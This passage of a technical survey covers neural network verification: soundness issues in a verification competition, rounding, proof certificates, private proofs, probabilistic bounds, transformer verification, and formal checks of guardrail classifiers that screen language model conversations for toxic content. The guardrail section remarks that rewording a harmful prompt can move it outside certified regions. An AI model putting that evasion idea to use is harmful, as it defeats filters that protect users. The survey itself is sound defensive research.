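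The reference run also rounds, so it can't settle cases very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes results reproducible but still dependent on the software used.

### Proofs that nobody can refute

The competition can award points for "unsat" answers (claims that no violation exists) that have not been proved. SobolBox, a tool that searches for violations by sampling, answers "unsat" when the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the competition credited it with 204 of them.

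On the vision transformers, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may use a much better method for these networks, or its bounds for them may be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where it proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. This difference is a reason for caution about the transformer results but doesn't show that they are wrong.

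As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but sampling can miss errors that affect only extreme inputs.

Some errors arise before the verifier computes any bound, because it parses the property file incorrectly. Until 2026, each team wrote its own parser for the competition's property files, and these parsers differed in subtle ways. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a precise grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. The organisers also want to explore using known answers, where they exist, as the ground truth in future competitions.

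### Rounding outward

The standard remedy for rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the four-term example, rounding down gives $-1-2\delta$ after the second term, $-2\delta$ after the third and $-1.5\delta$ at the end. The final result is below the true value of $-0.5\delta$, as a lower bound should be, so the region is not ruled out.

In back-substitution, whether a coefficient should be rounded up or down depends on the sign of the quantity it multiplies, which may not be fixed. A verifier can instead store a lower and an upper value for each coefficient, but that takes about twice the memory and more arithmetic. It also prevents the verifier from using ordinary matrix routines, because they round to the nearest representable number.

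Outward rounding can work on a GPU, since GPUPoly used it and was still far faster than the CPU version of DeepPoly. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, so that claim may not apply to all its competition results.

Outward rounding makes the verifier's calculation sound for the idealised network. The calculation covers the deployed network only if the bounds also allow for every rounding error possible in that network's arithmetic, whatever order it adds terms in.

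### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could also write out a certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the result. For a search with β-CROWN, the certificate could contain the tree of splits and, for every discarded region, the slopes $\alpha$, the multipliers $\beta$ and the data needed to confirm the hidden ranges. The program would check that every split has both halves, every $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and no $\beta$ is negative. It would then recompute each bound using outward rounding or exact fractions.

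The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found these numbers, because any allowed values give a valid bound. Bugs in the choice of splits, the gradient steps or the batching can therefore make the check fail, but they can't make it accept a false proof.

Certificates can be very large. Storing one slope per neuron for a network with 6,244 neurons takes 25 kilobytes in single precision, so the slopes for a million discarded regions would take 25 gigabytes, not counting the multipliers and hidden ranges. The checker also has to recompute one bound per region, although it doesn't have to repeat the tuning. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

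The checker may have bugs too. Developers could use a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the bounding rules are valid and that the checker applies them correctly. This takes a lot of work for each new operation, and the proof doesn't cover differences between the analysed and deployed networks unless the formal model includes rounding.

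### Proofs about a secret network

Checking a certificate normally requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing why. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to prove that small changes to a patient's reported symptoms won't change a model's risk prediction, without releasing the weights, which might reveal information about other patients.

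In the PANDA system, the network's owner publishes a commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then runs CROWN privately and proves that the resulting bounds follow from those weights. The search for good lines around each activation function happens outside the proof, which only has to show that the chosen lines are valid.

PANDA checks the lines with inequalities at four points. ReLU helps show why a few points can be enough. Its graph is convex, so a line above it at both $l$ and $u$ is above it everywhere in between. PANDA also supports sigmoid and tanh.

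For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. Earlier work on a related fairness property could handle only about 100 parameters. The person checking the proof doesn't have to trust the owner's software, because forging a proof would be computationally infeasible.

The proof uses whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. PANDA multiplies each quantity by a scaling factor and rounds it. With a factor of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.7386 becomes 739, which stands for 0.739. The arithmetic can then be checked exactly, but the result applies to the rounded network. Extending the result to the original network requires a separate bound on the difference between the two. Zhong and colleagues also build on CROWN without branch and bound, so their method cannot prove properties that need splitting.

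### Giving up certainty for tighter bounds

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method that gives tighter bounds but carries a small risk of error. It runs the network on random inputs from the input set and estimates each hidden neuron's range from the resulting values. Back-substitution then works as usual, but the relaxations are tighter because the estimated ranges are narrower than guaranteed ones.

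The basic guarantee comes from a statistical result by Samuel Wilks. It has two parameters, a coverage $R$ and a confidence $\psi$. With probability at least $\psi$ over the choice of sample, at most a fraction $1-R$ of the input set falls outside the estimated bound. For a single lower or upper bound, the required sample size $n$ satisfies

$$1-R^n\ge\psi .$$

With $R=\psi=0.99$, 459 samples are enough, however many inputs the network has. Raising $R$ to 0.9999 takes about 46,000.

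This guarantee allows exceptions, and adversarial examples may be among them. Let ten inputs each range from −1 to 1, and let

$$f=0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\cdots+x_{10}-9).$$

If all ten inputs are 1, $f$ is −0.5. But the neuron is active on only about one in 3.7 billion random inputs, so 459 samples will almost certainly include none that activate it. Ranges based on the sample alone would show the neuron as always inactive and $f$ as always 0.5. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because far less than 1 per cent of the input set gives values outside those ranges. Interval arithmetic, by contrast, immediately shows that the pre-activation can reach 1.

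Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that Wilks's result puts no limit on the size of a violation. They add two results based on extreme value theory, which uses the largest and smallest values in a sample to estimate how far the true extremes may lie beyond them. They conclude that the estimated ranges cover every input with high probability. This stronger claim depends on the unseen extremes following the pattern of the sampled ones, and they may not do so in an unusual or deliberately constructed network.

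With at least 99 per cent confidence, PT-LiRPA certified distances up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods did. Marzari and colleagues present it as a complement to formal verification for problems that exact tools can't settle. PT-LiRPA is better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to an attacker who looks for the rare exceptions.

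## Transformers and the activations of language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are much harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size, as the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition showed. Most of the difficulty comes from attention, which combines information from different words or image patches.

### What attention does to the bounds

A transformer represents each word or patch (a token) by a vector. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares every query with every key, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs weighted averages of the values:

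$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, and the middle step is the softmax function. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for this architecture. It had to handle two problems that plain ReLU networks don't have.

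Attention makes back-substitution harder in two ways. First, it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which vary with the input. A ReLU network multiplies varying quantities only by fixed weights, which back-substitution handles exactly. Second, each output depends on every token, so back-substitution through a text of $n$ tokens needs coefficients for all $n^2$ pairs of positions.

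For a product, Shi and colleagues use the lower plane given earlier for auto_LiRPA, together with a matching plane above:

$$l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y .$$

Let $x$ range from 1 to 3 and $y$ from −1 to 2. The lower plane is then $-x+y+1$ and the upper plane is $2x+y-2$. At the middle of the box, $x=2$ and $y=0.5$, the product is 1, the lower plane gives −0.5 and the upper plane gives 2.5. At the corner $x=3$, $y=2$, the product is 6. The upper plane is exact there, but the lower plane gives 0.

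That gap of 6 is the largest possible, and it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. Doubling both widths quadruples the gap, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the height of its triangle. Each attention score also sums many products, 64 in Shi and colleagues' main models. These gaps widen the ranges that enter the next attention layer, so the error grows quickly with depth.

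Softmax loosens the bounds further. Shi and colleagues break it into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and relax each nonlinear step separately. They bound the exponential from below with a tangent line that stays positive over the whole range. Otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero, and the sum's reciprocal would have no upper bound.

### The first results

Shi and colleagues avoid the $n^2$ pairs by carrying bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through everything else. On a small model for classifying Yelp reviews, this took 24 seconds and gave almost the same bounds as a fully backward calculation, which took 141 seconds. A fully forward calculation took 13 seconds, but its certified distance was about 40 per cent smaller.

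The main tests used transformers of one to three layers that classify sentences as positive or negative. The training data came from Yelp or the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. The verifier let the vector for one word move in any direction and searched for the largest Euclidean distance within which the classification provably stayed the same. The table gives averages over ten sentences and all word positions.

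| Data | Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

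Shi and colleagues computed the last column by trying every word in the vocabulary. The distance in that column may overstate the true distance, since a vector between words could change the answer at a smaller distance. But it hardly changes with depth, while the certified distance on Yelp falls from 48 to 7 per cent of it. With interval bounds, the certified distance shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer.

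Shi and colleagues also changed layer normalisation in these models. This step normally divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and the quotient can be very large if the bounds allow that deviation to be close to zero. With standard layer normalisation, the certified distance for the one-layer Yelp model was only 0.019, so they removed the division, which barely changed accuracy. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, as "too challenging to be tightly verified".

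### An exact answer for softmax

Later work has tightened the bounds on individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives better softmax bounds and tests them on small MNIST attention models and an SST transformer. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes exactly the smallest possible value of $\sum_j c_ja_j$, which the verifier needs when it has a range for each score and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each attention weight $a_j$.

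Suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each score ranges from 0 to 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and $e\approx2.718$. Each weight is then at least $1/(1+2e)\approx0.155$. Bounding the weights separately gives a lower bound of $0.155+2\times0.155\approx0.47$ on the weighted sum. This bound is looser than necessary, because the weights add up to 1 and can't all be at their minimum at once.

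Changing a single score moves the weighted average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves eight combinations. To make the average small, the high scores should go to the tokens with the smallest coefficients, which leaves four:

| Tokens with high scores | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| first | $3/(e+2)\approx0.64$ |
| first and second | $(e+2)/(2e+1)\approx0.73$ |
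| all | 1 |

The exact minimum is therefore about 0.64. With $K$ tokens there are $K+1$ candidates, and sorting the coefficients takes most of the computation. No method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can give a better bound. The remaining looseness comes from elsewhere in the verifier, such as treating the scores as independent when they all depend on the same input.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi put this step into a CROWN-style verifier called Vertex-CROWN. The table shows the percentage of images certified. The MNIST models contain little beyond attention. The other two add a small feed-forward network, for which the verifier uses the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds.

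| Task | $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The MNIST rates cover only correctly classified images, while the other two cover all images. The networks classified 70.8 and 34.6 per cent of those correctly. The improvement is large, but most of these rates are still low for such easy tasks. Wong and Kolter certified 94 per cent of MNIST test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$ in 2018, although they had trained their network to suit the bound.

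On some small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN also did better than a branch-and-bound search that was allowed ten minutes per problem. In one setting, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5 per cent of cases in less than a tenth of a second each, compared with 50 per cent for the search. All these models have a single block, so the results don't show how well the method works on deeper models.

### Products written as ReLUs

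Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bounds on products instead. A second plane, $p_2=u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y$, also lies below $xy$. It is exact at the opposite edges of the box from the first plane, $p_1$. Shi and colleagues had shown that both have the same average error, and simply used $p_1$. The larger of the two is a tighter bound, but it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues write it as

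$$\max(p_1,p_2)=p_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2-p_1)$$

and replace the ReLU by its lower line, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is the plane $(1-\alpha)p_1+\alpha p_2$, and gradient steps can tune $\alpha$ just as they do in α-CROWN.

A mixture of the two planes can give a tighter lower bound than either plane alone. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both equal the same input $t$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The product is $t^2$, which has a minimum of 0. The first plane becomes $-2t-1$ and the second $2t-1$, and each has a minimum of −3. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the $t$ terms cancel and the bound is −1.

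Liu and colleagues tested their tool, BuFFeT, on SST and Yelp models with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Again, only one word's vector could change. With one layer, the tuned version certified about the same distances as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, but its average time on SST rose from 11 to 974 seconds. Liu and colleagues report these distances rather than the share of sentences certified at a fixed $\varepsilon$, so it is hard to tell how close the bounds are to the true limits.

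The networks in these experiments are all far smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is small by current standards.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ball around a word's vector may contain few other meaningful words. A proof for the ball may then cover few actual changes in wording. The auto_LiRPA experiment with synonyms, described earlier, addressed a more natural question because its input set came from actual word substitutions.

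### Boxes around stored vectors

So far, "activation space" has meant the set of on/off patterns of ReLU neurons. In work on language models, it usually means the space of vectors that a hidden layer can produce. A point in this space is a list of real numbers, and a region is a box or other shape, often drawn around vectors recorded from example texts. A verifier that starts from such a region can skip the earlier layers.

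The safeNLP benchmark from VNN-COMP takes this approach. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes this vector as input. Each input set is a box around the vectors for several versions of one sentence. Most of the 2026 problems have counterexamples, but each counterexample is a vector in a box, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

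The shape of the box therefore matters. Suppose three versions of a sentence have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). An upright box around them includes (0, 2), which is far from all three. A box with one side along the diagonal shrinks to the line segment joining them. ANTONIO, a framework for building such benchmarks, introduced boxes rotated in this way. Even a well-fitted box may miss the vector of a new paraphrase, and then the proof doesn't cover that paraphrase.

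### Guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply boxes of this kind to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's conversations for harmful content. They train three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. Each classifier reduces the text to a final hidden vector $h$ and computes the score $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

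The verification covers only this last step. Since the sigmoid always increases, the lowest score over a box with bounds $l$ and $u$ occurs where $w^{\top}h+b$ is smallest:

$$\min_{l\le h\le u}\,(w^{\top}h+b)\;=\;b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i).$$

This is interval arithmetic, which is exact here because the entries of $h$ vary independently within the box and no layer follows. The check needs no relaxation or search.

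Kezins and colleagues recorded the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts and drew rotated boxes around them, first one box for all of them and then smaller ones around clusters. They tried to prove that the classifier flags every point in the boxes. The proof failed in every configuration for all three models, which means that each time at least one box contained a point that the classifier scores as harmless. They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes".

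A failing point doesn't show that any harmful text gets past the classifier, because there may be no text that produces that vector. In many dimensions, a box can fail even if every recorded vector passes easily. Suppose a vector has 100 independent entries, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the classifier flags it if the sum of the entries plus 30 is greater than zero. At the worst corner of the box, where every entry is −1, the total is −70. But the sum of the entries typically differs from zero by only about 6, so the chance that any of 10,000 recorded vectors fails is below one in a thousand.

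Kezins and colleagues agree that they can't turn a failing point back into text. As evidence that the holes are real, they point out that some of the 10,000 prompts already scored far below the threshold, as low as 0.002 for GPT-2. The classifier does miss these prompts, but a single box around all the prompts contains them, so it was certain to fail, and running the classifier had already revealed the problem. The result for the smaller boxes is less predictable, because the clustering can leave out outlying prompts.

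The boxes also describe harmful text poorly. In a test with new prompts, the single box for Llama contained only 23 per cent of the harmful ones, so even a successful proof would not have covered the rest. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83 per cent of the harmful prompts but also at least 44 of the 100 harmless ones, so a good classifier should fail a test that requires it to flag everything in that box.

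### What the probabilistic certificates measure

Kezins and colleagues also modeled the harmful vectors with Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves in many dimensions. The final step turns each Gaussian into a one-dimensional bell curve of pre-sigmoid scores, so a standard formula gives the share above the threshold. They tried two thresholds, one that best balanced missed harmful prompts against false alarms and a cautious one low enough to catch every harmful prompt in a test set of 100.

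| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Harmful test prompts caught | Certified share | Cautious threshold | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% | 0.15 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% | 0.13 | 100% |

The certified shares are calculated from the fitted curves and may not match the share of actual prompts caught. At the cautious threshold of 0.13, BERT's certificate is 100 per cent, yet at least one of the 10,000 prompts used to fit the curve scored only 0.070. Llama caught every harmful prompt in the test set but has a certificate of only 80 per cent. Its vectors have too many entries for a full Gaussian fit, so Kezins and colleagues ignored the correlations between entries, which may have distorted the result.

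BERT's figures show how sensitive a classifier can be to its threshold. The jump from 55 to 100 per cent suggests that many harmful prompts score close to 0.48. A lower threshold catches more of them, but at 0.13 BERT also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

None of these certificates covers the transformer that produces the vectors. If an attacker rewords a harmful prompt to move its vector outside the region, the certificates no longer apply.

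### Certifying circuits

Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep its components and replace the activations of all the others, which is called patching. The replacements are usually zeros or averages, so the test shows only that the circuit works with those values.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to test whole ranges of replacement values for the activations outside a circuit. Suppose a network outputs $h_1+0.2h_2$, and the proposed circuit keeps only $h_1$. On an input where $h_2=0.05$, replacing $h_2$ with 0 changes the output by 0.01. But if $h_2$ can reach 1 on other inputs, replacing it with 1 changes the output by 0.19, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.1.

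The check joins two copies of the network into one. The first copy runs on an input $z$ that can vary within a chosen set, and it supplies the replacement activations. The second runs the circuit on a fixed input with these replacements. The verifier then bounds the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's output. Because the replacements come from $z$, the network produces every combination in the exact problem for some input, whereas a box drawn around stored vectors may include combinations that no input produces.

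To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier proves that the output stays within the tolerance. They compared the resulting circuits with those found by the usual methods. The table shows the percentage of circuits that stayed within the tolerance for the whole range of replacements, and the average time the certified method took.

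| Data | Zero patching | Average patching | Certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 100 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0 | 55.7 | 100 | 715 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0 | 40.5 | 100 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1 | 63.3 | 100 | 176 s |

The method guarantees the 100 per cent, since it accepts only removals it can prove safe. The more informative result is how often the usual circuits failed, even though all three methods found circuits of similar size. The usual methods took less than a second. In a similar test over ranges of inputs, circuits chosen by sampling did worse still on three of the four datasets, scoring 9.5 per cent on TaxiNet, 19.2 on MNIST and 27.6 on the traffic signs. They scored 46.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

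All these networks are small image models. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. It uses random deletions rather than bound propagation.

Other methods bound the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt is harmful or breaks some other rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compute such bounds by adding up the probabilities of checked responses. This requires only ordinary runs of the model and has worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.
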